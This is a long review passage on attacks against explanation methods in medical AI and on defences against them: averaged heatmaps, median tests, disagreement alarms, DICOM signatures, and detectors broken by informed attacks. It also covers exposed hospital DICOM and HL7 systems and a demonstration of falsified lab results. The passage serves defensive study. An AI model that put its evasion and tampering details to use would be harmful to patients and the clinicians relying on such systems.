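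On untouched images, the experiments mostly favour the average. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, removed parts of everyday photographs in order of supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction collapsed. On five standard networks, the average matched or beat every individual method. On two small networks trained on simple pictures of digits and clothing, it did only about as well as the best ones. Rieger and Hansen suspect that methods disagree less on easy tasks, which would fit the equation, since averaging removes that disagreement.

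### An attacker who knows the mixture

Rieger and Hansen then attacked the average on 100 ImageNet photographs, none of them medical, using the VGG16 network. The average combined three methods: the plain gradient; Guided Backprop, a gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They left out Integrated Gradients because it takes about thirty times as much computing, but attacked it separately for comparison.

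The attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their proportions, and could change the photograph but not the network. In the main test, the attacker tried to make the heatmap resemble that of another photograph. In an extra test, the attacker tried to empty the heatmap in a central square covering a quarter of the image. The table shows how much the attack raised the heatmap's similarity to the target; 0 would mean no effect.

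| Heatmap under attack | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Importance left in the square | Mean squared change to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% | 0.0013 |

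Measured by correlation, the average moved about a third less than the single methods did. That is a real improvement against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except how to change the weights. But the average is still far from safe, because a 0.54 increase in correlation is a large shift towards a false picture, and the attack on the square removed 86% of the importance originally there.

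In the last column, the attack on the average changed the photograph less than any other attack did, about half as much as the attack on the plain gradient and an eighth as much as the one on Guided Backprop. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence that the average is robust. But an attacker who was free to change the photograph as much as in the other tests might have moved the average further. A fair comparison would allow every attack the same amount of change.

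The choice of methods also limits the result. Rieger and Hansen left out Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods for scans, because they concentrated on methods that earlier attacks had already broken, so their experiment doesn't show how mixtures that include it would perform. They did include Guided Backprop. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites Adebayo and colleagues' finding that this method works like an edge detector, drawing much the same outlines whatever the network has learned. A third of the averaged heatmap therefore comes from a method that may tell a clinician little about the model.

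Rieger and Hansen also tested an attacker who doesn't know which method the defender uses. Changes designed to fool Guided Backprop worked much less well on LRP. A defender could therefore choose a method at random for each scan. If there were three methods and attacks never carried over between them, an attacker who guessed the method would succeed about a third of the time. An attack on one particular scan would then probably fail, but someone with thousands of scans to work with could still succeed often enough to discredit the system.

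### What happens when two methods move together

Averaging explanations protects less well when one attack can shift several methods at once. Suppose an attack makes one of three methods put 0.9 of its weight on the wrong region of a scan, while the other two still put 0.1 there. The average puts (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37 on the wrong region, so most of the weight stays elsewhere. If the attack also shifts a second, related method to 0.9, the average rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63, which puts most of the weight on the wrong region.

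If m of J methods are misled, the wrong region gets 0.1 + 0.8 × m/J, so adding methods helps only if they resist the attack that misled the others. Five variants of Grad-CAM might offer no more protection than one, because the same attack could mislead them all.

The wrong region can stand out even with only 0.37 of the weight, because people see the brightness of pixels, not a region's total. Suppose the misled method puts its 0.9 on 100 pixels in the wrong region, while the other two spread theirs over 2,000 pixels in the right region. After averaging, each pixel in the wrong region has a weight of about 0.0037, more than ten times the 0.0003 or so for each pixel in the right region. Smoothing every heatmap to a similar coarseness before averaging would reduce this effect.

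Another option is to take the median at each pixel instead of the mean. If an attack misleads one of the three methods into scoring a pixel 0.9 while the other two score it 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the misled method has no influence. But if the attack misleads two methods, the median is 0.9, the score the attacker wanted. The median therefore suits a defender who is confident that an attack will reach only a minority of the methods.

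The explanations can also be weighted unequally. *MESD* (2026) proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups of patients or customers. It combines SHAP and LIME in a weighted sum, and the user can weight each by its reliability. It cites work by Bhatt, Weller and Moura for the claim that combining explanations makes them less vulnerable to attack, but Rieger and Hansen describe that work as aiming at simpler explanations, not at resisting attacks. SHLIME, which also combines SHAP and LIME, belongs with the other defences for patient records.

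It isn't obvious in advance which methods will change together under attack. The three that Rieger and Hansen combine are fairly similar, since they all send a signal backwards through the same network. LIME instead queries the model on altered copies of the image. The usual attacks can't target it directly because they need a gradient that links the heatmap to the pixels. That is a reason to include at least one method of this kind, although an attacker could still search for a manipulation by trial and error.

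Closely related explanation methods can also behave differently. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, and compared each network's heatmaps at two stages of training, with no attacker involved. They used 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages. To measure change, they divided the area that both heatmaps marked by the area that either marked, so 1 means no change.

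| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both refinements of Grad-CAM, yet the network with the most stable explanations differs between them. For COVID-19 images on InceptionV3, the overlap was 0.72 with one and 0.40 with the other. The experiment concerns retraining, so it doesn't show how the two methods would respond to an attack, but it does suggest that related methods can't be assumed to behave alike. A defender can test this by attacking each method in turn, measuring how much the other methods' explanations change, and combining the methods whose explanations change little when another method is attacked.

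### Averaging one method over noisy copies

SmoothGrad needs only one explanation method, the plain gradient. If zₙ is the random noise in copy n of the scan, the average over N copies is

g(x) = (1/N) Σ |∇f(x + zₙ)|

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the scan, and some versions average before dropping the sign. The averaging counters the sharp curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues blamed for the original attacks, because an attacker has to find a place where most of the surrounding gradients are wrong in the same way. Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging different methods has a similar smoothing effect with less computing. Under some conditions, random smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which belongs with the other certificates.

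An average is sensitive to extreme values. If a pixel scores 0.1 in nine noisy copies and 0.9 in a tenth, SmoothGrad gives it 0.18. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a statistical test of the median, called MeTFA (median test for feature attribution). MeTFA works with any method that scores pixels or features.

To decide whether a pixel matters, MeTFA sets a threshold, say 0.5, and counts how many noisy copies of the image give the pixel a higher score. If the pixel's median score were 0.5 or less, each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding the threshold. With ten copies, the chance of nine or more exceeding it would be at most 11/1,024, or about 1%, so a pixel that passes in nine copies counts as important at the usual 5% level. Eight copies would not be enough, since the chance of eight or more could be as high as about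 5.5%. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed heatmap. For each pixel, it calculates a range that probably contains the median and averages only the scores inside that range. With ten copies and 95% confidence, a standard range runs from the second-lowest score to the second-highest. In the example above, the range would contain only scores of 0.1, so the stray 0.9 would not affect the average.

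MeTFA's advantage over SmoothGrad is small in practice. Gan and colleagues found that its heatmaps varied between 2% and 11% less from run to run. Most of the benefit comes from using noisy copies at all, since even ten of them cut the plain gradient's variation by more than half.

For the importance map, MeTFA tests each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image separately. If every pixel's median were exactly at the threshold, about 2,500 would pass by chance at the 5% level. Gan and colleagues chose not to correct for this because the correction would need far more noisy copies. Isolated bright pixels in the map therefore mean little, though a solid patch is more convincing.

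The MeTFA paper tested its method as a defence by attacking three explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and MASK searches for a small region whose removal changes the prediction. The attack on these two came from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* and changes the prediction while preserving the explanation. The attack on the third, LRP, came from Dombrowski and colleagues and changes the explanation while preserving the prediction. The table gives the average distance per pixel between the heatmap and the attacker's target, so a larger number is better for the defender.

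| Method | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

MeTFA tripled the distance for CAM when the attacker didn't know about it, but an adaptive attacker undid more than half of that gain. For LRP, the distance nearly doubled, and knowing about the defence hardly helped the attacker. For MASK, MeTFA increased the distance only slightly, even when the attacker didn't know about it.

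These numbers are hard to use for two reasons. First, they measure the heatmap's distance from the attacker's target, and a heatmap can be far from the target without being close to the truth. Even a uniform grey rectangle might score well. Gan and colleagues show examples in which a plausible heatmap returns, but they don't report the average distance from the original. Second, when the prediction is wrong and the heatmap no longer looks normal, the patient benefits only if the clinician notices.

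The other problem is that the adaptive attack had to bring both the smoothed and unsmoothed heatmaps close to the target. A real attacker would care only about the heatmap on the screen, and dropping the unnecessary condition might make the attack stronger. Gan and colleagues call the tested attack the strongest adaptive one because it used exactly the defender's settings, but an attacker can adapt more than the settings.

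Combining explanations of noisy copies of an input can't correct an explanation that is wrong everywhere. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that MeTFA removes noise but does little for a method with a major fault, such as giving every feature the same score.

### Raising an alarm when methods disagree

Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, proposes a five-layer warning system for hospitals that use digital twins, which are computer replicas of patients kept up to date with data from wearable devices and medical records. After the system collects the data and makes a prediction, it runs several explanation tools side by side and issues a warning if they disagree. A person then checks the warning before the result reaches the doctor. Imam also suggests that designers and medical staff agree beforehand on which features point to which diseases, so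 that a sudden change in those features stands out.

The accompanying experiment used a public stroke dataset with 5,110 patients. Imam trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and explained it with SHAP, LIME, a tool called ELI5 and the forest's own ranking of features. The explanations showed that age mattered most. Imam then played the attacker, relabelling 25 two-year-old patients as having had a stroke and retraining the model. This is a poisoning attack in which the attacker uses the explanations to choose which labels to change.

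The random forest's accuracy stayed at 0.88 after the attack, but the feature rankings changed. Before the attack, age ranked first and body mass index second in both SHAP and ELI5. Afterward, age still ranked first in both, but gender was second in SHAP and the patient's type of work was second in ELI5. In the forest's own ranking, blood glucose replaced body mass index.

SHAP and ELI5 agreed on the top two features before the attack but not afterwards, as the alarm requires. However, LIME disagreed with them even before the attack, ranking gender first, so an alarm that compared all the tools would have gone off on the clean model. Imam doesn't set a threshold for disagreement or count how often the alarm would go off, so the experiment shows that rankings can change but doesn't test the alarm.

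LIME's results are also hard to interpret. The table gives a "value" of 61 for age, 202.21 for glucose and 29.88 for body mass index. These look like one patient's measurements, and they are identical before and after the attack. The rows changed order, and their order may reflect influence, but nothing shows how much the influence scores changed.

The unchanged accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 173 of the 3,577 test patients had had a stroke, so a model that always predicted "no stroke" would be 95% accurate. The random forest detected only 24% of the strokes. After the attack, the test set contained 190 stroke labels. If it held the same patients as before, 17 of the 25 false labels were in the test set, leaving at most eight in the training data.

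That makes the missing baseline a serious gap. Imam didn't retrain the model on clean data to see how much the rankings move without an attack. Random forests involve chance, and so does the technique Imam used to balance the classes, which creates artificial stroke patients. In UK primary care records, *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* found that the top ten features in both SHAP and LIME changed when only the proportion of lung cancer cases in the training data changed. The attack may have caused the reshuffling below first place in the stroke experiment, but the same reshuffling could also happen every time someone trains the model.

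### How often honest explanations disagree

An alarm triggered by disagreement between explanations is useful only if disagreement is otherwise unusual, and it often isn't. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. Agreement also varies between clinical models. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of the disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they agreed completely on the top three. A disagreement threshold that works for a heart failure model could therefore be useless for a liver model.

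*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes a complete diabetes prediction system with a disagreement flag. The system compares each feature's rank under SHAP with its rank under permutation importance, which measures how much the model's accuracy drops when that feature's values are shuffled among patients. It flags a patient when the two ranks for any feature differ by more than three places. It flagged 71.7% of patients even with no attacker involved.

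Some disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance is expected, because SHAP explains individual patients and permutation importance describes the whole model. High blood pressure came first out of twelve features in one ranking and last in the other. Kishore and Navaneethan intend the flag to inform the doctor, not to serve as a security alarm. It couldn't pick out manipulated records, because it went up for every patient whose record lacked the key blood tests and for nobody else.

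Small, harmless changes to the data can also cause disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact numbers with broad bands, as a hospital database might do with age. With three bands, the median shift in SHAP values was about 5% of the total score, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. The top three never changed. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. An alarm should therefore compare only the top few features.

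Because attacks are rare, even a much better alarm would be wrong most of the times it went off. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, one of them manipulated, and the alarm catches 95% of manipulated scans but also flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it would raise about 500 false alarms (9,999 × 0.05) and 0.95 real ones, so only about one alert in 530 would be genuine. Checking them all at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, and staff who have dismissed several hundred false alarms will probably dismiss the real one as well.

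For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. To be about 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, the hospital would have to run the alarm on 30,000 clean scans without a false alarm.

The alarm is more useful for spotting an attack on many scans at once. If someone manipulated 100 of the 10,000, the expected number of alerts would rise from 500 to 590. Chance would normally move the total by only about 20 either way, so the increase would stand out even though most alerts were still false. A hospital could track the weekly rate of disagreement and investigate a jump, without asking a radiologist to review every alert. A new scanner or a software update could cause the same jump, so the investigation should check for those first.

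### Attacks on every method at once

An attacker who knows about the alarm can look for one change that moves all the heatmaps to the same false place. This is harder than fooling a single method, but it is unclear how much harder. Rieger and Hansen's attack targeted the average of three heatmaps, which an attacker can shift by moving two of them a long way and leaving the third alone. They don't report how far the heatmaps disagreed afterwards. A system that showed the average and also checked for disagreement would block that shortcut, but it would still raise the false alarms.

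Recent attacks work on a wider range of explanation methods. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, the explanation-preserving attack succeeded against three methods from two families. Integrated Gradients was harder to control than the other two, which learn to mark the important stretches of a signal. Switching between these methods would not have removed the vulnerability. However, success against each method separately is weaker evidence against combining them than a single altered signal that fools all three would be.

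The attack in *eXIAA* (2025) needs only black-box access. It alters an image using the explanation of another image from the class the model considered second most likely. The change disrupts the explanation while barely affecting the prediction. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't stop the attack, because it isn't built around one model's weights. A defender who relies on a mixture should therefore include an attack like it in the tests.

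An attacker who controls the model can defeat a combined explanation more directly. Rieger and Hansen excluded this case from their experiment, noting that when Heo and colleagues changed a network's weights, the manipulation carried over to every explanation method they considered. The average of several false heatmaps is also false, and an alarm triggered by disagreement between the methods fails because they agree.

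Developers can even train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds a term to the training objective that rewards a model when different explanation methods give similar results, which lets the developer choose how much disagreement to allow. A hospital could use this legitimately to reduce false alarms, but a dishonest vendor could use it to suppress disagreement that would reveal a problem. Agreement between explanations is therefore weak evidence about a model from a vendor the hospital doesn't trust, and checking such a model requires examining its weights and the software around it.

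## Checking scans and records before they are explained

Averaging or comparing explanations leaves the altered scan in the system. A hospital can also try to keep the alteration from reaching the model. It can require proof that a file is the one the scanner produced, look for traces of tampering, or clean every image in case someone has altered it. Laboratory values and other entries in a patient record need different checks.

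### Where an attacker can alter a scan

A scanner saves each image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file holds the pixels along with the patient's name, the time and the machine's settings. The scanner sends it across the hospital network to a central image archive (a PACS), and radiologists' workstations and diagnostic software fetch it from there.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) describe how an attacker can reach a hospital's scans in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. The attacker can get in through the Internet or the hospital's Wi-Fi, or walk in and plug a device into the network. An attacker who reaches a single scanner can alter only that machine's images, one at a workstation can alter the scans that one doctor opens, and one inside the archive can alter every stored scan.

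Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* describes a 2019 demonstration in which a researcher used deep learning to add or remove signs of disease in scans on their way from the scanner to the archive. Radiologists nearly always missed the changes. Such an attacker doesn't need to falsify the explanation too, because a heatmap marking the fake tumour would correctly show what the model relied on. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) still consider faint noise the more likely attack, since it is easier to produce and certain to look realistic.

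In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the Internet and, after discarding decoys and faulty replies, found 3,979 DICOM systems that accepted connections without a password or encryption. For ethical reasons, they sent only a test message and didn't try to read or upload images. They also installed six DICOM products on their own computers. With the firewall off, any computer that completed the opening handshake could use every command, including the one that stores a new image.

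It is hard to tell how many of the open systems belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, and many of the systems run open-source software that is also used in printers and custom servers. But an earlier study they cite found over 16 million personal records on a similar number of open servers, so real patients are affected.

An altered copy in the archive does no harm until someone opens it or runs the model on it. A model that analyses each scan on arrival is vulnerable to tampering mainly between the scanner and the computer running the model. If a model compares new scans with old ones, tampering anywhere in the archive can also affect its results.

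### How a laboratory value travels

A blood result goes from the analyser to the laboratory's information system and then to the patient record, usually as a text message in a format called HL7 version 2. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain that this format has almost no built-in security, so the hospital has to protect the network around it. They found 917 HL7 systems open to the Internet. None showed any sign of real authentication, and only 14 seemed to check the names of the sender or receiver. The researchers sent only a harmless query, but they assume an outsider could alter data on almost all of these systems.

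UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes an attack that a team of doctors and computer scientists carried out on a test network. They placed a computer between the laboratory system and the patient record and changed the results in transit. They made normal blood tests suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes, or extremely low potassium. Treating a healthy patient for either condition could be fatal.

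Attackers don't seem to be searching the Internet for HL7 systems yet. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and logged 3,425 DICOM requests but no HL7 requests. Nearly all the DICOM requests either tested the connection or searched for patients. This suggests that attackers were more interested in stealing data than in altering it, although the decoy sent fixed replies and so gave them little to alter.

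### Proving where an image came from

A digital signature lets the receiver check whether a file has changed. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel, and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner holds. This encrypted hash is the signature, which is stored in the DICOM file. The receiving computer decrypts the signature with the matching public key, computes the hash again from the pixels it received, and compares the two hashes. They will differ if even one pixel has changed by one shade of grey.

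Signing reduces the perturbation budget ε to zero for an attacker who tampers afterwards. This holds whether the attack targets the prediction or the explanation, and whichever model the hospital uses. Knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker who lacks the private key.

DICOM has supported signatures since 2001. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, defines a creator signature, which shows that the pixels have not changed since the scanner made the image. The later *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also includes an authorization signature, which a technician or doctor uses to confirm that these are the pixels they approved. The standard still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers can construct two different files that have the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so a hospital should require the newer SHA-2 family.

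The creator signature must cover the pixels, equipment details and examination identifiers. It does not have to cover the patient's name and number, presumably because hospitals sometimes have to correct them. Unless the manufacturer chose to sign those fields too, an attacker could put another patient's name on a correctly signed scan without invalidating the signature. The heatmap would still explain the scan accurately, but it would be attributed to the wrong patient.

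| Where the tampering happens | Does the creator signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Before the scanner signs | No |
| Between the scanner and the archive | Yes |
| In the archive | Yes, if the scanner signed the original |
| Between the archive and the model | Yes, if the model's computer checks it |
| In the analysis software, after the check | No |

Diagnostic software usually resizes a scan or adjusts its contrast before the model reads it, and either step would break the signature. The software therefore has to check the original file first. Nothing protects the pixels after that, so the check should run on the same machine as the model, as late as possible.

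Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that where both signed and unsigned images are in use, an attacker can delete a signature instead of forging one. To prevent this, the receiver has to reject unsigned files, which DCMTK, a free DICOM toolkit, can be set to do. The receiver must also accept only keys it already trusts, or the attacker could sign the altered scan with a new key. But a hospital can't reject unsigned images while some of its scanners are unable to sign.

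Hospitals can work around this by placing a small computer beside each old scanner to sign images as they come out. The computer will sign whatever it receives, so the cable from the scanner needs protection. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) suggests a simpler scheme in which the scanner stores a hash of each image at capture for later reference. If the hospital keeps these hashes in a separate database, an attacker gains nothing by deleting data from the image file.

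Signatures can't help when the data are false from the start. If a technician scans one patient under another's name, the scan still carries a valid signature. Signatures also can't catch a patient who alters a photograph of a mole before uploading it to a skin-cancer app, because the app has no trusted camera whose signature it could check. And they don't prevent a vendor who controls the software that draws the heatmap from manipulating it.

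Signing an archived image today shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because faster computers and better mathematics gradually weaken them. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to keep re-signing a large archive. An outside service could instead certify the date of each hash, but those certificates expire too and may need renewing.

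Another option is to watermark the image with a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, which is harder to remove than a signature. Watermarks degrade the image, and there is no standard for them. A network might also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

### How widely hospitals use signatures

Indirect evidence suggests that signed images are rare in clinical use, though there seems to be no published count. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most scanners don't support signatures. Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist who led a study of DICOM security, told Diagnostic Imaging that hospitals can't use most of the standard's security features because manufacturers haven't implemented them.

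Managing keys has long been an obstacle. Someone has to issue a key for every scanner, replace it when it expires and cancel it if a thief copies it. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed this problem to the lack of a shared system. According to the blogger tmart234, in *DICOM Security 102*, a DICOM working group has proposed automating key management.

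DICOM has offered encrypted connections for even longer, and their use gives a rough comparison. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, found that only 5 of 3,627 exposed servers used the port reserved for encrypted traffic. Publicly reachable servers are badly run almost by definition, so well-managed hospitals probably do better. Desjardins advises radiology departments to require security features in their purchase contracts, since manufacturers have little reason to add what nobody requests.

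### Detecting and cleaning altered images

A detector looks for evidence of manipulation in the image, so it needs no cooperation from the scanner's manufacturer. Some detectors search the pixels for patterns that known attacks leave. Others monitor the network while it processes the scan and flag unusual activity. This takes little computing, but false alarms are again a problem. One detector that Levy and colleagues tested was set to flag 5% of clean scans, the same rate as in the earlier example.

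Cleaning changes every image before the model processes it, so nobody has to decide which ones are suspicious. This is usually done by training a second network to restore damaged images. An autoencoder, for example, compresses the image and then rebuilds it, ideally without the attacker's noise. A diffusion model adds random noise of its own and then removes all the noise step by step.

Cleaning requires extra computing on every scan and poses some risk to the diagnosis, because a network that removes faint patterns might also remove a small nodule or a hairline fracture. It can also disturb the explanation, as JPEG compression did in the skin-lesion benchmark. A hospital that cleans images should therefore clean all of them, and compare heatmaps from cleaned scans only with each other.

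### Five defences against an informed attacker

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical images. They tested each one against the attack used in the paper that proposed it (the original attack) and against an attack they designed to defeat that defence (the informed attack). The informed attack made changes no larger than the original paper had allowed.

MGM is a detector. It records the outputs z of the network's last hidden layer for many clean scans and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with centre μ and covariance Σ. It then flags any scan whose distance from the centre,

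D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

is too large. The informed attacker added this distance to the goal of the attack, so that the altered scan had to fool the model and look normal to the detector. The exact formula made the calculation unstable, but the plain squared distance ‖z − μ‖² worked well enough to deceive the real detector.

GMM fits a separate distribution for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The attacker first pushed the scan towards the nearest wrong diagnosis, then adjusted it until it looked like a typical case of that diagnosis.

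The Ensemble defence averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The attacker defeated it in one step by calculating a change against each network separately and averaging the changes.

Of the five defenses, the Denoiser is the closest to cleaning scans, because it builds a denoising autoencoder into the classifier. Its designers claimed protection only against attackers who don't know the model's weights, so Levy and colleagues attacked it without using the weights. They trained their own networks with the same design, used those networks to create altered scans, and tested the most effective scans on the real model.

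The RBF defence adds layers of radial basis functions, units that respond strongly only to inputs near a learned pattern. The attacker defeated it by taking many small steps, trying several attack algorithms and keeping the best result for each scan.

The table gives classification accuracy in percent. The two rows marked "outline" are for models that trace a tumour or a skin lesion, and give the overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 100.

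| Defence and images | Clean scans | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Informed attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser, chest X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF, chest X-rays | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM, chest X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
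| RBF, brain MRI (outline) | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin lesions (outline) | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

MGM and the Ensemble performed very well against the original attacks but offered almost no protection against the informed ones. Across the six classification tests, the informed attack cut accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points compared with clean scans. GMM and RBF performed slightly better because their gradients were harder to calculate, but their accuracy was still below 23%, which is too low for safe use.

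MGM's AUC for telling attacked scans from clean ones fell from 0.97 to 0, which means that it scored every attacked scan as more normal than every clean one. A defender could respond by also flagging scans that are unusually close to the centre, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an average distance instead of the smallest one.

The Denoiser recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy even against the original attack, and it failed almost completely against an attacker who didn't have its weights. The second failure may be exaggerated, because only the most effective altered scans were tested.

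Some of the other numbers need caution too. Levy and colleagues replaced the networks in the Ensemble and RBF defences because the original designs did poorly on their data, so they did not test exact copies of those defences. They also don't explain why the defended skin-lesion model scored higher under attack (83.3) than on clean images (77.6). Every defence's performance fell so far that neither problem changes the overall conclusion.

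*Medical Aegis* (2021) reports a better outcome. Its defence makes the network's internal features harder to manipulate and adds a detector that looks for traces of an attack, especially in the early layers. In the paper's own tests on two public medical datasets, the defence stopped most attacks, including an adaptive one. However, it wasn't among the five defences that Levy and colleagues attacked, and attacks by a defence's own designers are a weaker test than attacks by others.

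Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should focus on signatures and ordinary system security (encrypting network traffic, installing updates and keeping intruders out of the archive). They reason that all five defences leave the attacker a usable gradient, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Unlike the operator of a face-recognition camera, a hospital controls the image from capture to analysis and can stop outsiders from tampering with it.

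That argument is convincing for hospital scanners, but it depends on a closed network, and the thousands of open DICOM systems show that networks aren't always closed. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. For instance, a hospital would sign its images and also authenticate every computer that sends them, or install a firewall and also monitor the network for intruders.

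### What carries over to explanations

All of Levy and colleagues' attacks targeted predictions, and there seems to be no equivalent test for explanations. In their survey of the field, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no cleaning method that anyone had evaluated against attacks on explanations. They expect cleaning and detection to work about as well against these attacks as against attacks on predictions, because attacks on explanations need changes to the image at least as large.

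The informed attacker's method should carry over too. Someone who wants a wrong diagnosis, a normal heatmap and a quiet detector can look for the change within ε that minimises

(prediction error) + a × (heatmap error) + b × (detector score),

where the errors measure the distance from what the attacker wants, and a and b set the priorities. Each extra goal leaves the attacker less room, so this is probably harder than fooling the model and the detector alone. How much harder is unknown.

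Detectors like MGM may do worse against prediction-preserving attacks than their published scores suggest. MGM monitors the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates its prediction. An attack that keeps the prediction almost constant may barely change that layer, and MGM would then miss it even if the attacker did not know about the detector. This is an inference from how MGM works, and it would be easy to test.

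Some detectors treat a strange heatmap as a sign of an attack, and researchers are still proposing new ones, as in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). These detectors miss attacks that preserve the explanation, and Bortsova and colleagues say that attackers can easily evade this kind of detection once they take it into account.

Cleaning can fail for the same reason. Februus, a defence against backdoors, uses Grad-CAM to find the trigger, then removes that part of the image and fills in the gap. Noppel and Wressnegger note that an attack on the explanation bypasses this defence. If the heatmap highlights another area, Februus replaces a harmless patch and leaves the trigger in place. A defence for explanations therefore has to rely on something the attacker can't change through the explanation, such as a signature.

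### Checking the values in a patient record

Most record systems can run range checks, which reject impossible values and highlight those outside normal limits. Plausibility checks compare several values, for example to see whether a patient's height, weight and body mass index agree. Both need few resources and catch typing errors and careless attackers. But the false potassium result in the University of California demonstration could pass a check for impossible values, since some real patients have extremely low potassium.

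Small changes within normal limits are even harder to catch. Suppose a simple risk model adds 3 percentage points for each g/dL of haemoglobin below an average of 15, and 10 points for each mg/dL of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, above an average of 0.9. Because the model just adds up its inputs, these contributions are also the SHAP scores. An attacker raises a man's haemoglobin from 14 to 15 and his creatinine from 0.9 to 1.2.

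| Record | Haemoglobin | Creatinine | Score for haemoglobin | Score for creatinine | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 14 | 0.9 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Altered | 15 | 1.2 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

All four values are normal for an adult man, so no range check would flag them. The predicted risk is the same in both records, but the explanation now points the doctor to the patient's kidneys instead of his blood count.

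Comparing each result with the patient's previous ones could reveal the jump in creatinine, if recent results exist. The attacker can respond by altering measurements that normally vary a lot from day to day, or by spreading the change over more features.

A stronger check compares the patient record with the laboratory's own copy. The University of California attack inserted false values between the two systems, so the laboratory still held the true ones, and a nightly comparison would have found every altered result. This check works roughly like a stored hash for scans and has the same weakness, in that it can't catch an attacker who controls the laboratory system. It also can't verify the answers patients give on a form, because there is no second copy to compare.

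## Protecting SHAP and LIME in risk models built on patient records

Checking the values in patient records does not protect against a vendor who manipulates the model's explanations. The vendor can leave every patient's data intact and still show false explanations, because SHAP and LIME rely only on the model's answers to queries, and the vendor controls those answers. SHAP scores also depend on a reference group of patients, and whoever chooses that group can shift the scores.

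Most of the experiments use three public, non-medical datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). Each is a table with one row per person or place, much like a set of patient records, so the attacks should work similarly on hospital data, though the success rates may differ.

### How a model can hide a feature

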